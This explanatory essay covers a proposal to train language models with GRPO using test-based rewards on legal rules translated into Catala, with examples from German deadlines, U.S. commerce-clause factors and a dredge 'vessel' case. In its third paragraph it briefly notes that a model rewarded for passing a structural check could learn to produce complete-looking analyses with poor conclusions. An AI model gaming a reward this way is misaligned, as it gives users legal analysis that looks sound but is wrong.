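Heydari and Leowald (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, propose a reward that does not depend on how courts ruled. A language model translates a legal rule into a computer program, and a separate checker runs tests on the program, drawn from legal commentaries and worked examples. A valid program gets full marks if it passes the tests and partial credit if it fails them, while an invalid program gets nothing. GRPO then trains the model to favor translations that score higher.

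German deadlines suit this method well. Suppose a letter that arrives on Saturday, January 31, 2026, gives someone one month to respond. February has no 31st, so the period would end on February 28. That is a Saturday, so the deadline moves to Monday, March 2. If a judge miscounted, a label taken from the ruling would repeat the mistake, while a correctly written program would not. Catala, the programming language that the proposal builds on, has helped reveal a bug in the software that calculates French family benefits.

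The method is much weaker when a rule depends on judgment. For example, whether the U.S. Congress may regulate an activity can depend on five factors, including whether the activity is "economic in nature". The checker can confirm that an analysis covers the required factors in the right order, but not that it assesses any of them correctly. A model rewarded for passing this check could learn to write complete analyses with poor conclusions.

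The program can also encode the wrong rule, and the checker will then approve wrong results. Heydari and Leowald cite a study in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala and 88.8 percent of its code had valid syntax. But code with valid syntax can still misstate the law. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge both limits and have not yet compared their design with other systems.

They expect the method to cover more of the law over time, because each precedent settles a question that used to require judgment. One of their own examples shows the risk of relying on precedent in this way. A federal appeals court held that a dredge, a floating machine for digging underwater, was not a "vessel", because it considered the question settled by an earlier ruling. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2005. A program that encoded the appeals court's rule would have rewarded models for the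 answer the Supreme Court rejected.
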